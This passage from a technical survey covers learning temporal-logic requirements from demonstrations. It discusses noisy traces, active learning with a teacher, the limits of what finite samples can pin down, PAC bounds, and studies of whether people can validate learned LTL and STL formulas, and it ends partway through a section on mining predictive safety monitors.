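The recordings so far have been accurate, but a faulty sensor can add a fact to a trace or leave one out. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) assumes that at most k facts in each trace are wrong. Its program replaces each trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k facts. A formula fits a positive demonstration if it is true of at least one trace in the group, and a negative demonstration if it is false of at least one. The method therefore needs both kinds of demonstration.

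For two time steps and two predicates, a group with k = 1 has five members. Ten time steps and three predicates give 30 facts, so a group has 31 members when k = 1 and 31,931 when k = 4.

The results are weak. One true requirement for a heating and cooling system was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), meaning that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four settings, the program returned G(AC → occupied), which means that the air conditioning is on only when someone is in the room. This reverses the rule and omits the temperature. The program also did not recover the exact formula in any of the six tests on other requirements. Fahim and colleagues say that it recovered part of the temporal structure in five of these six, but two of the six learned formulas contain no temporal operator.

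Its formulas were usually closer to the truth than those of a method that allows for wrong labels but not for wrong facts in the traces. However, allowing for errors in the traces makes more formulas fit, including short ones that don't capture the intended requirement. Fahim and colleagues make this problem worse by also letting the formula misclassify between 14% and 25% of the groups.

### How learned formulas differ from learned rewards

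The usual way to learn a task from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, such that maximizing the total reward reproduces the demonstrated behaviour.

A standard reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot must visit an office before it goes to a waste container. You can't tell from its position in the corridor between them whether it has already been to the office, so a reward based on position can't express the rule. Engineers can add a memory of past visits to the state, but they have to know that the order matters. LTL can express the rule directly as (¬container) U office. Chou and colleagues report that reward learning works well for short tasks with a single goal but can do poorly on tasks with several stages. It can also pick up details of the training environment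 that don't apply elsewhere.

Rewards express degrees of preference better than LTL formulas do. A reward can score a ten-second delivery slightly higher than an eleven-second one, while an LTL formula either accepts or rejects each. Chou and colleagues combine the two by learning a formula for what the task requires and a cost function for what the demonstrator prefers.

The difference between formulas and rewards is especially clear when someone adds a rule later. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points per parcel and loses 1 point per second, and an engineer adds a 5-point penalty for crossing a wet floor. The robot will still cross the floor whenever this saves more than five seconds. To prevent that, the engineer has to compare the new penalty with every other number in the reward. With formulas, the engineer joins the old requirement and G ¬wet with "and", and every trace that satisfies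 the result avoids the wet floor. For reasons like this, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues argue that formulas combine more safely than rewards.

Combined formulas can also conflict. If the only route to the customer crosses the wet floor, no trace satisfies both the rule to reach the customer and the rule to avoid the wet floor, and the combined formula doesn't specify which rule to break. A reward function always ranks the available options, even if the ranking isn't what the engineer wanted.

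### Asking a teacher about disputed traces

Demonstrations leave many questions open, which a program can put to a teacher. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, by Roy and Huang, presents a method in which the teacher mainly judges whether particular traces are acceptable. Some earlier methods required the teacher to judge a whole formula and supply a counterexample if it was wrong, which takes more expertise.

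The program works in LTLf and keeps the version space, which is the set of all candidate formulas that agree with every label so far:

1. Ask the teacher to label a few starting traces, ten in the experiments.
2. List the formulas up to a certain size that agree with these labels, and take a smallest one as the current hypothesis.
3. Pick a rival from the list and compute a trace on which it disagrees with the hypothesis. If there is none, the two are equivalent, so drop the rival without a question.
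4. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the trace, and discard every formula that gets it wrong. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no rival remains.

In Roy and Huang's example, a robot must make a delivery after each pickup, without picking up anything else in between. In LTLf, this is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). The run starts with two labelled traces instead of ten. The teacher accepts a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects a pickup and a delivery that happen at the same moment.

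At one point, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which only requires a delivery at some later step, and the rival is the correct formula. The hypothesis accepts the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", but the rival rejects it. The teacher also rejects it, so the program replaces the hypothesis with the rival. The program needed 20 labels in total, or 16 when the teacher also hinted in ordinary language that a delivery should follow each pickup.

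Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with two to seven nodes. For 20 of them, the program could query any sequence of events. The other 16 belonged to small simulated environments, such as an office and a taxi service, where the program queried only possible traces. It found a correct formula in every run. Beyond the first ten labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more when it could query any trace and 2.5 more in the environments, where formulas that differ only on impossible traces count as the same.

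The largest searches generated up to 5.1 million formulas and took about eight seconds on average. A few questions are enough because each answer can eliminate a large share of the candidates. If every answer halved the list, 23 answers would reduce 5.1 million formulas to one, and many of the formulas are equivalent, so they don't need to be told apart.

This works only if the program compares the hypothesis with all its rivals. When Roy and Huang let it stop after three rivals had produced no question, it found the target in 64 to 100 of 100 runs on arbitrary traces, depending on the order of the rivals. The worst order put the most similar rivals first, and these were often the same requirement in different words, so the program stopped before reaching real alternatives.

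### Adding explanations in ordinary language

Because a label doesn't show why a trace is wrong, Roy and Huang's program can ask the teacher a general question, such as "Is something required missing?", and then a specific one about which event is missing and when. It uses the answer either to rank the candidates or to search first among those that match it.

Restricting the search with correct answers to the general question reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 for arbitrary traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments. Using them only for ranking saved almost no labels. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only for ranking, but when it used them to restrict the search, it found the target in 54% to 74% of runs. This is because the program widens the search only if no formula that matches the hint fits the labels, so a wrong formula that happens to fit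 can end the search too early.

Language can also be part of the initial input. Roy and Huang describe an earlier method by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar that takes one example trace and a written description of a robot's task, generates candidate formulas, and asks the user about behaviours that distinguish them. The description can help because a single trace contains many irrelevant details, and the trace can help settle what an ambiguous sentence means. But the method considers only a restricted set of candidates, so if the intended formula isn't among them, the method can't find it, whatever the user answers.

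Roy and Huang assume that someone has already translated the specific hints into logic correctly. They suggest that a language model could do the translation, but they did not test this.

### What a mistaken teacher would do

The teacher in all these experiments was a program that knew the target formula and never gave a wrong label. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with wrong labels to future work. Their proof that the learning program finds the target also depends on correct labels.

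A single wrong label, such as accepting "pickup, pickup, deliver", would make the program permanently discard the correct formula. The program then settles on a formula that fits the wrong label, or moves on to larger formulas if none of the current size fits. If a person mislabels 5% of traces independently, the chance of getting 16 labels right is 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 44%, so the correct formula would be lost in more than half of runs. With a 1% error rate, it would still be lost in about 15%.

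Real error rates might be higher for these questions than for ordinary traces. The program selects cases on which plausible formulas disagree, and these are often cases the teacher has never considered.

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the 44% to about 89%, but the teacher would have to give 48 answers instead of 16. This helps with random slips, but a teacher who misunderstands the task will probably give the same wrong answer each time. The program could also lower a formula's probability after a disagreement instead of discarding the formula, as Shah and colleagues do with demonstrations. The correct formula could then recover from a wrong label, but the teacher would have to answer more questions.

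## How far examples determine the requirement

Even a teacher who makes no mistakes can label only finitely many traces. Ten Cate and colleagues study when a finite set is enough to determine a formula. A set of labelled traces "uniquely characterizes" a formula within a class if the formula fits all the labels and every other formula in the class that fits them is equivalent to it. A program that searches the class for a formula that fits the labels can then return only that formula or an equivalent one.

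Whether examples determine a requirement depends on which formulas are allowed. For example, three two-step traces can be labeled according to p ∧ X p, which means "p holds now and at the next step". In the accepted trace, p holds at both steps. In one rejected trace it holds only at the first step, and in the other only at the second. If formulas can use only p, q, "next" and "and", then p ∧ X p is the only one that fits these labels, up to logical equivalence. If they can also use "or", then (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits too, because q never holds in these traces.

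### Why a finite sample leaves rivals

Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022), in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, show that even a very simple formula can be impossible to characterize. Suppose a vault should open only if two guards turn their keys at the same moment. With p for the first key and q for the second, the requirement is F(p ∧ q). Its rivals let the guards take turns instead:

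- R₂ = F(p ∧ F q)
- R₃ = F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F p))
- R₄ = F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ F q))), and so on.

Accepted traces can't rule out any of these. "Eventually" includes the present, so a single moment with both keys turned satisfies every Rₙ. In a rejected trace the keys never turn together, so each turn in Rₙ needs a time step of its own. The table shows which rivals accept three traces that the teacher has rejected:

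| Rejected trace | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ | R₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| p, q, p | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| p, q, p, q | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A longer trace rules out one more rival, but R₅ still fits all three. If the longest rejected trace has 1,000 steps, R₁₀₀₁ fits every label but is still the wrong requirement, because it would allow the vault to open for guards who alternate 1,001 times.

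Deadlines cause the same difficulty. Ten Cate and colleagues note that no finite sample can distinguish "eventually p" from every formula of the form "p within n steps". If the lift came within 90 steps in every accepted recording, "the lift eventually comes" and "the lift comes within 90 steps" both fit. An accepted recording with a longer wait would rule out the 90-step deadline, but a later deadline would still fit.

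When all of LTLf is available, every formula φ that fits the sample has a non-equivalent alternative that also fits. Let L be the length of the longest trace in the sample. The formulas φ ∨ X<sup>L</sup> true and φ ∧ ¬X<sup>L</sup> true both agree with φ on traces of up to L steps, so both fit the labels. The first accepts every longer trace and the second rejects every longer trace, so at least one of them isn't equivalent to φ.

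ten Cate and colleagues went through every combination of the usual operators, including a strict "later" that excludes the present moment. With two or more predicates and at least one temporal operator, only six combinations and their subsets allow unique characterization over finite traces:

- "later", "next" and "and"
- "eventually" and "or"
- "eventually" and "not"
- "eventually", "later" and "next"
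- "next" and "not"
- "later" and "not"

Some of these combinations also allow the constants "true" and "false". None of the six contains "until", and none contains both "and" and "or". Even the common rule G(button → F lift) cannot be written with any of them, because it needs "eventually", "not" and "and".

### What restores uniqueness

One remedy is to stay within one of these small fragments. The fragment with only "later", "next" and "and" can express "visit the office and later the container" but not "never enter the wet area", so it is of little use for safety rules.

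Another is to limit the size of the formula. Rₙ has 3n − 1 nodes, so a limit of 20 nodes leaves only R₂ to R₇, and the rejected trace p, q, p, q, p, q, p eliminates all six. Fortin and colleagues prove a general version for formulas that describe one sequence of events using "next", "eventually" and "and". For any size limit n, two accepted traces and one rejected trace with n alternations characterize F(p ∧ q). But the user has to choose the limit before knowing the requirement, and the program can't find a requirement larger than the limit. In the experiments of *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang set the limit one node above the size of the target, which a real user wouldn't know.

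Infinite traces help with some formulas. If p and q alternate forever, the trace satisfies every Rₙ but not F(p ∧ q), so rejecting this one trace eliminates all the rivals. Nobody can record such a trace, although a person could judge a description of it. But ten Cate and colleagues show that F(p ∧ q ∧ F(r ∧ F(p ∧ q))) has no finite characterization even with infinite traces. Characterizing it requires "transfinite" traces, which continue after infinitely many steps. With these, every formula built from "eventually", "later", "and" and "or" has a finite characterization, but the sample they construct is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The result does not hold if "not" or "next" is added.

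Their most practical proposal is the schematic example, a pattern that stands for many finite traces. For F(p ∧ q), two patterns are enough, even against all other LTL formulas over p and q:

- Accept any number of arbitrary steps, then a step with both p and q, then any number of arbitrary steps.
- Reject any number of steps, none of which has both p and q.

Together these patterns cover every possible finite trace, so no competing requirement fits all of them. This coverage also makes them hard to supply, because a person who can label them correctly has already stated the whole requirement in another notation. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that such patterns suffice for formulas built from "later", "and" and "or". They believe, but have not yet proved, that the patterns don't suffice for all of LTL.

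### The number of traces that makes a large error unlikely

Data that can't identify the formula exactly can still show that a formula is rarely wrong. The usual guarantee of this kind is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Neider and Gavran contrast this approximate learning with their own task of fitting a sample exactly.

Take a finite class of N formulas that contains the true requirement, and draw m traces independently from some distribution. A formula's error rate is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a trace from this distribution. The bound follows in four steps:

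1. A formula with an error rate above ε agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε.
2. It agrees with all m labels with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>.
3. There are at most N such formulas, so the probability that any of them fits all the labels is at most N e<sup>−εm</sup>.
4. To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε.

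For a million formulas, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives (13.8 + 3.0) ÷ 0.01, or 1,682 labelled traces. With that many, any formula in the class that fits all the labels is wrong on at most 1% of traces, however the program chose it. The table gives other cases at 95% confidence:

| Formulas in the class | Maximum error rate | Labelled traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed before the test) | 1% | 300 |
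| 1 million | 1% | 1,682 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1% | 3,754 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 16,812 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 168,113 |

Making the class a billion times larger only slightly more than doubles the number of traces required, because that number grows with the logarithm of the class size, N. Lowering the permitted error increases it far more. A single formula requires the fewest traces, and Roy and Huang use this case to test a finished formula on fresh random traces.

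The bound assumes that the labels are correct and that some formula in the class fits them all. If no formula fits perfectly, a standard variant still guarantees that every formula's error rate on the sample is within one percentage point of its true error rate, but this takes about 87,500 traces for a million formulas. STL has infinitely many formulas, so the simple version applies only after restricting the thresholds and time bounds to a grid. For a class of 10 million formulas, the size of the database built by Saveri and Bortolussi, 1% error requires 1,912 traces, but their human activity data contain 94. Under this bound, a formula that fits all 94 could still be wrong on about 20% of new recordings, though it may well do much better because the bound covers the worst case.

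### What the guarantee leaves out

The error rate is defined over the distribution that supplied the traces. Suppose a learned formula is wrong only about wet floors, and 0.5% of the training traces contain one. Its error rate is at most 0.5%. If an operator moves the robot to a building where 20% of traces contain a wet floor, the error rate can rise to 20%, and the PAC bound doesn't account for this change. Traces that a falsifier or query program chose also violate the assumption of independent draws, which is why Roy and Huang's test uses new traces.

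Rare catastrophes are a problem even when the distribution stays the same. If one trace in 10,000 contains a collision, there is an 85% chance that 1,682 random traces contain none. In that case, a formula whose only error is accepting collisions fits all the labels. Its error rate of 0.01% is far below the permitted 1%, so the guarantee holds even though the formula is useless as a safety rule.

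Roy and Huang found something similar when they tested formulas from the version of their program that stops after comparing three rivals. For arbitrary traces, 60 random tests per formula exposed all 44 wrong formulas the program had returned. For the simulated environments, 60 tests per formula exposed three of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 exposed 21. The simulated office accounted for 105 of the 135, and 300 tests exposed only six of those. Random actions seldom led to situations where the formula and the true requirement disagreed. In 20,000 further random runs, each formula that escaped detection was wrong at most 0.2% of the time.

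### Rival formulas for the same benchmark

Published mining results contain rivals too. Candussio and colleagues searched for a formula that separates normal from anomalous speed recordings of a simulated train, using four versions of their Transformer. The best formula from each version made no errors on its test traces:

| | Formula | What it requires of the speed x |
|---|---|---|
| A | F<sub>18–22</sub> G<sub>13–16</sub> (x ≤ 4.823) | Low for four steps in a row, somewhere between steps 31 and 38 |
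| B | G<sub>16–19</sub> F<sub>12–18</sub> (x ≤ 1.894) | Low now and then between steps 28 and 37 (one low reading at step 32 is enough) |
| C | G<sub>≥13</sub> (x ≤ 24.64) | Low from step 13 to the end |
| D | ¬F<sub>≥16</sub> (x ≥ 1.538) | Low from step 16 to the end |

A train that stays slow until step 60 and then accelerates past every threshold satisfies A and B but violates C and D. B would even accept a train that speeds at every step except 32. The four formulas probably do equally well because the anomalous trains in this dataset can already be identified around steps 28 to 38. Any of the four can classify these recordings, but A and B would make no sense as speed limits.

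The thresholds are harder to compare because the table may mix two scales. Programs that search among formula vectors work on signals rescaled by their mean and standard deviation. A value of 1.538 is ordinary for a rescaled signal, but 24.64 is implausibly large. The differences in timing do not depend on the scale.

Comparing raw thresholds can make similar rules look very different. For the human activity data, Saveri and Bortolussi report G(x ≥ −0.75), and Candussio and colleagues report G<sub>≥2</sub>(x ≥ 33.62). Here x is the standard deviation of a person's acceleration, which can't be negative, so in the original units G(x ≥ −0.75) would be true of every recording. The −0.75 must therefore be on the rescaled axis, although Saveri and Bortolussi say that they convert thresholds back. If the data had, say, a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8.5, then −0.75 would correspond to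 33.6, and the formulas would differ only in whether they check the first two steps.

For the simulated linear system, the two learned formulas have opposite inequalities. Saveri and Bortolussi's formula, F<sub>≥70</sub>(x ≤ 1.16), requires a low value at some point late in the trace, while Candussio and colleagues' formula, F(x ≥ 0.1918), requires a high value at some point anywhere in the trace. Changing the units can't reconcile them, because a signal that stays very high satisfies only the second formula and one that stays very low satisfies only the first. However, the two groups may have generated or labelled their simulated traces differently, so this pair is weaker evidence than the train example.

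Even the two nearly identical "until" formulas for the ship tracks classify some ships differently. The formula from Nenzi and colleagues' genetic program rules out completing the approach before time 49, so it rejects a fast ship on the normal route, while the retrieval program's formula accepts it.

### Missing predicates and flawed data

All of this assumes that some formula over the recorded variables expresses the requirement. If two traces have identical records but differ in something unrecorded, every formula classifies them the same way. Suppose a car's log includes its speed but not pedestrians. Thirty recordings show the same speeds, but reviewers accept 20 and reject 10 because someone was on the crossing. Any formula misclassifies at least 10 of the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind won't help.

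If identical records have opposite labels, a variable may be missing. Records of noisy real-valued signals are never identical, so a program may instead fit the labels using an accidental difference in speed. If every recording comes from an empty road, the labels don't conflict, so they provide no evidence of a missing variable.

Predicates can be too limited in form to express a requirement even when the log contains the right variables, as with the FrozenLake rule about holes. The network in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) learns thresholds for one coordinate at a time, so it can't learn "stay at least 5 apart" from the positions of two ships unless somebody adds the distance between the ships as another signal.

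A predicate that is never true in the data also leaves more than one formula that fits. Fortin and colleagues give an example with a strict "until", which ignores the present moment. Suppose the true rule is that the robot docks at the next step. The rival formula "alarm until dock" also lets the robot wait for as long as an alarm is on. If no recording contains an alarm, the two formulas agree on every recorded trace, and they can differ only once an alarm occurs.

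Data from a flawed system cause a different kind of error, because a formula can fit the data perfectly and still describe the wrong behaviour. If drivers in the sample go up to 75 in a 70 zone and all the traces are labelled positive, the tightest speed limit that fits the data is 75. A monitor built from that limit will never report speeds between 70 and 75. The PAC bound measures agreement with the labels, so more data of this kind only increase confidence in the limit of 75. Adding negative traces doesn't help if the people who label them share the drivers' habits.

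### Ways to narrow the choice

The most common reply to underdetermination is to prefer small formulas. *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* justifies its search from small to large by Occam's razor. In the vault example, F(p ∧ q) has four nodes and R₂ has five. Once the labels rule out every other formula with up to four nodes, a search from small to large returns F(p ∧ q), the right formula, even though infinitely many larger formulas also fit the labels.

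ten Cate and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a suitable fixed learner. Over finite traces, every LTL formula has a "characteristic sample", after which the learner returns that formula and no further correct label changes its answer. A smallest-first learner needs one separating trace for each non-equivalent formula that comes earlier in its list. This can take exponentially many traces, and neither the learner nor its user can tell from the data alone when the sample is complete.

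Preferring small formulas also creates a bias against exceptions, which matters for safety. "The door stays locked" is shorter than "the door stays locked unless the fire alarm sounds", so a program that tries the smallest formulas first leaves out the exception until a trace with a fire alarm requires it. Size also doesn't always settle the choice. In the train example, it would favour C, and also D once someone rewrites D as an "always" formula, but the two still differ in their starting times and perhaps in their thresholds.

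Asking an engineer about a disputed trace is more direct. The engineer can reject the train that is slow until step 60 and then speeds, and that one label eliminates both A and B. If the class has N formulas with different meanings, Roy and Huang prove that their program needs at most N − 1 such questions after its starting labels. In practice it needed only a handful. When the program may ask only about traces that an environment can produce, it cannot detect some differences between formulas. In the taxi simulation, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and then deliver" agree on every possible trace, because delivery requires a pickup. They could disagree if someone reused the formula in another simulation.

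Background knowledge can rule out rival formulas before anyone labels a trace. If an engineer tells the program that a speed limit applies throughout the journey, this eliminates A and B, and a physical model can exclude behaviour that no train could show. This information comes from the engineer instead of the data, so a mistaken constraint can exclude the correct formula no matter how many traces there are.

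Asking a teacher questions can also correct for flawed data, because the teacher can reject behaviour that the recorded system always repeated without consequence. This helps less when a predicate is missing. If the log records only speed, the answer to "Is this trace acceptable?" may depend on who was on the crossing, but Roy and Huang's program accepts only yes or no.

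## Whether people can validate a learned formula

Besides judging disputed traces, an engineer can read the learned formula and decide whether it is the right requirement. This is a common reason for learning formulas instead of training a neural network to classify traces. Neider and Roy, for example, name interpretability and mathematical precision as LTL's two main benefits.

The usual evidence for interpretability is that the formula is short, measured by the number of nodes in its syntax tree. Miners search for small formulas, and the Transformer decoder tends to shorten the ones it decodes. But a short formula can still be hard to judge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, quote this learned formula as a simple case:

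The formula is (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where φ₁ = G<sub>470–491</sub> (z < 1.69), φ₂ = G<sub>473–490</sub> (v<sub>y</sub> ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ = F<sub>473–491</sub> (y < 10.54).

The formula has only 12 nodes, but to validate it, a reader has to know what the variables measure, why the limits are 1.69 and 3.31, and whether anything important happens before step 470.

Siu and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that claimed temporal-logic formulas were interpretable. Three of them cited social science research to support the claim. None had tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the formulas.

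### Two experiments on validation

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people, mostly volunteers from the general public. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. An STL formula limited where blue could go and when. Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

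Each formula contained 17 to 49 symbols and appeared in raw form, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants got 45% of the cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Neither the format nor the size of the formula made a significant difference to accuracy, although errors rose slightly with size. Participants preferred the English text but were not measurably more accurate with it. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (rank correlation with score was 0.28), but the participants who had it were very confident, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

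Participants usually judged valid formulas correctly but misjudged most formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan. Mistaking an invalid formula for a valid one is worse for safety than the reverse, because it means approving a requirement that permits failures.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people validate formulas better when they have to work out examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. The formulas used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

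One group answered without drawing anything. The other two groups first had to draw paths that satisfied the formula, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a monitor checked each path and rejected any that violated the formula.

| Group | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
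| Drawing, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is not clearly better than the 45% in the earlier study, because that study offered three answers instead of two. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect this time, but only seven participants knew them well.

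Without feedback, 34% of the paths that people drew violated the formula. However, when the formula was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. This is probably because an invalid formula can still allow many winning paths, so finding three of them is weak evidence that the formula is valid, whereas finding one losing path that it allows shows that it is invalid. One participant imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and looked for ways the formula would allow this. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases.

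Both experiments tested mostly beginners on artificial games, so engineers who know their own system might do better. But "win the game" is much simpler than most real intentions. A program could have checked these answers, because the rules for winning were already precise. People are needed most when nobody has written the intention down that precisely.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later study, is more encouraging. It presents ASQ-IT, an interface for asking about an agent's behaviour, and reports that people with no training in logic could use it to express queries in LTLf and understand the results, though some struggled with parts of the syntax. But finding examples of a behaviour is easier than deciding whether a formula rules out every bad behaviour.

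### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English. In the main survey of 57 students, 23% of the translations were wrong. Among 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, 15% were wrong. Translating from English into LTL was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

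Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later extended the catalogue of errors. It includes these, with "red", "green" and "blue" standing for lights that are on:

- **"Until" without an end.** The formula red U green requires green to come on at some point. Half of the 57 students in the first study showed signs of believing that red could stay on forever instead.
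- **"Until" as a switch.** Some readers think red U green requires red to go off when green comes on. It doesn't.
- **An imagined "always".** The formula red → X X X red applies only to the first moment of the trace. Readers often take it as a rule for every moment.
- **"Eventually" as "the first time".** For "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), including researchers at a symposium on LTLf. This formula also accepts a trace in which red comes on, goes off, comes on again and then stays off.
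- **"Next" as a duration.** X X X blue means that blue is on three steps from now. Some beginners think it means that blue is on for the next three steps.
- **A forgotten last step.** In LTLf, red ∧ ¬X blue is true of a trace with a single red step, because X blue is false when there is no next step. Some readers assume that the formula requires a second step.

All of these misreadings except the first make the formula seem stricter than it is, so a reviewer could easily approve a formula that is too loose. Suppose a program learns button → F lift instead of G(button → F lift). The learned formula covers only a button press at the first moment, but a reviewer who expects the usual lift rule may assume the missing "always" is there.

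Better teaching may help people validate learned formulas. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built an automated tutor around misconceptions about linear temporal logic (*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, 2025).

### Translating formulas into ordinary language

Replacing the symbols with English words didn't measurably improve accuracy for Siu and colleagues' participants. Hurley and colleagues deliberately gave no full English translations, citing earlier experiments in which such translations led readers to use everyday reasoning where they needed logic.

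There is better evidence for specification patterns, which are standard forms for common requirements that hide the underlying temporal logic. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments, with 216 participants in total, in which people understood patterns better than LTL. In a separate experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that people also wrote requirements more correctly with patterns. To benefit from this, a miner can use the patterns as its templates.

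Neural networks can produce freer translations. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a system that translates between English and LTL in both directions. To translate English into LTL, a language model first writes a sentence in a restricted form of English, and a fixed set of rules converts it into a formula. A checker then tests whether the formula is satisfiable (some traces satisfy it) and non-trivial (some traces don't). If the formula fails, a repair program tries to fix it with small edits.

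Although 86% of the system's formulas passed the checks, only 28% were equivalent to the reference formulas. So at least 58% passed but differed in meaning from the reference. Some of these may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. "Blue will turn on", for example, can mean that blue is on now or later, or that it switches from off to on. Several students surveyed by Greenman and colleagues chose a reading that the researchers had not intended.

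Other systems also translate English into logic, which helps people write requirements more than it helps them review learned ones. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) adds conformal prediction to the translation. *ReasonSTL* (2026) targets STL, and its test set includes special predicates for a signal crossing a threshold, which can express the "switches on" reading directly.

People need a translation from logic into English to review a learned formula. Quansah and Bonnah's system rewrites the formula in its restricted English, then turns that version into an explanation that uses the definitions of the atomic predicates. They report that human evaluators found the explanations fluent, accurate and appropriate to the context. They say the explanations let domain experts validate requirements without special training.

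Good ratings can't support a claim that strong, because a reader can understand an accurate explanation and still not notice that the requirement permits a failure. English can also make a formula's structure ambiguous. The published rewriting rules contain no brackets, so (G p) ∧ q and G(p ∧ q) both become "always, p and q". The program presumably marks the difference, since Quansah and Bonnah report that all 15 million formulas they tested converted back correctly, but a domain expert would also need to be able to see that difference.

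Translating the explanation back into LTL and comparing the result with the original formula could catch some errors. But if that translation were right only 28% of the time, most correct explanations would fail the test.

### Judging traces instead of formulas

A person can also validate a requirement without reading the formula, by looking at traces it accepts or rejects. The formula is too loose if it accepts an unacceptable trace and too strict if it rejects a good one.

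The later survey by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues offers some indirect support. The table shows the share of wrong answers for three kinds of question:

| Group | Does this trace satisfy the formula? | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly symposium attendees | 8% | 20% | 34% |
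| 31 beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the groups answered different sets of questions, but every group did best on traces. Respondents still had to read the formula. A reviewer who compares a trace with their own intentions does not need to know formal logic, so that task should be easier, although neither this survey nor the two validation experiments tested this.

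The main weakness is that traces show only some of the behaviour a formula allows, and a random selection can easily miss rare, dangerous behaviour. The reviewer must also recognise a dangerous trace, which may be difficult if the trace is a long table of numbers.

Choosing the traces carefully helps people validate a formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing them a varied set of traces that barely satisfy the formula, meaning those with very low robustness. If a program has learned a speed limit of 75 from drivers in a 70 zone, such a trace might show a car driving at 74.9. An engineer who knows the real limit would see the mistake immediately.

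However, this works only for conditions that the formula mentions. If a learned formula for a delivery robot has no term for wet floors, its robustness doesn't depend on them, so a search for low robustness does not favor traces with wet floors. Traces on which two candidate formulas disagree can reveal a missing rule if one of the candidates contains it. Otherwise, someone has to think of wet floors without help from the formula.

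People can also use traces and formulas together. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving situations from a safety standard into STL, describes a tool called STL Debugger. Users write a formula, look at example traces that the tool generates, and revise the formula if the traces don't match what they intended. The researchers found the tool useful despite their background in logic, but did not measure how many errors it prevented.

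Siu and colleagues likewise recommend showing example behaviour next to a formula. They also suggest asking people which of several formulas is valid, rather than whether a single one is. This might counteract the tendency to answer "valid", but reviewers would need the option to reject every formula, since a miner may not have found the right requirement.

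## Using a learned requirement to monitor, train and verify a system

A formula that is rarely wrong on recorded traces may be good enough for a monitor, because the system keeps behaving much as it did in the recordings. The standard is higher for training, because training changes the system's behaviour to fit the formula. It is highest for verification, because engineers then rely on the formula for every trace the system can produce.

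### Monitors that predict a violation

Safety rules often refer to quantities that a system cannot measure. Designers may require a car to keep a distance between 5 and 15 from the car ahead, but the car itself may have only a camera image. In a simulator the true distance is available. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, use this to mine formulas that predict a violation from the car's own data:

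1. Simulate many drives, recording both the true distances and the data available to the car.
2. Label each drive safe or unsafe with the designers' rule.
3. Cut the last 100 steps from the car's own data, so that the prediction comes early enough to act on.
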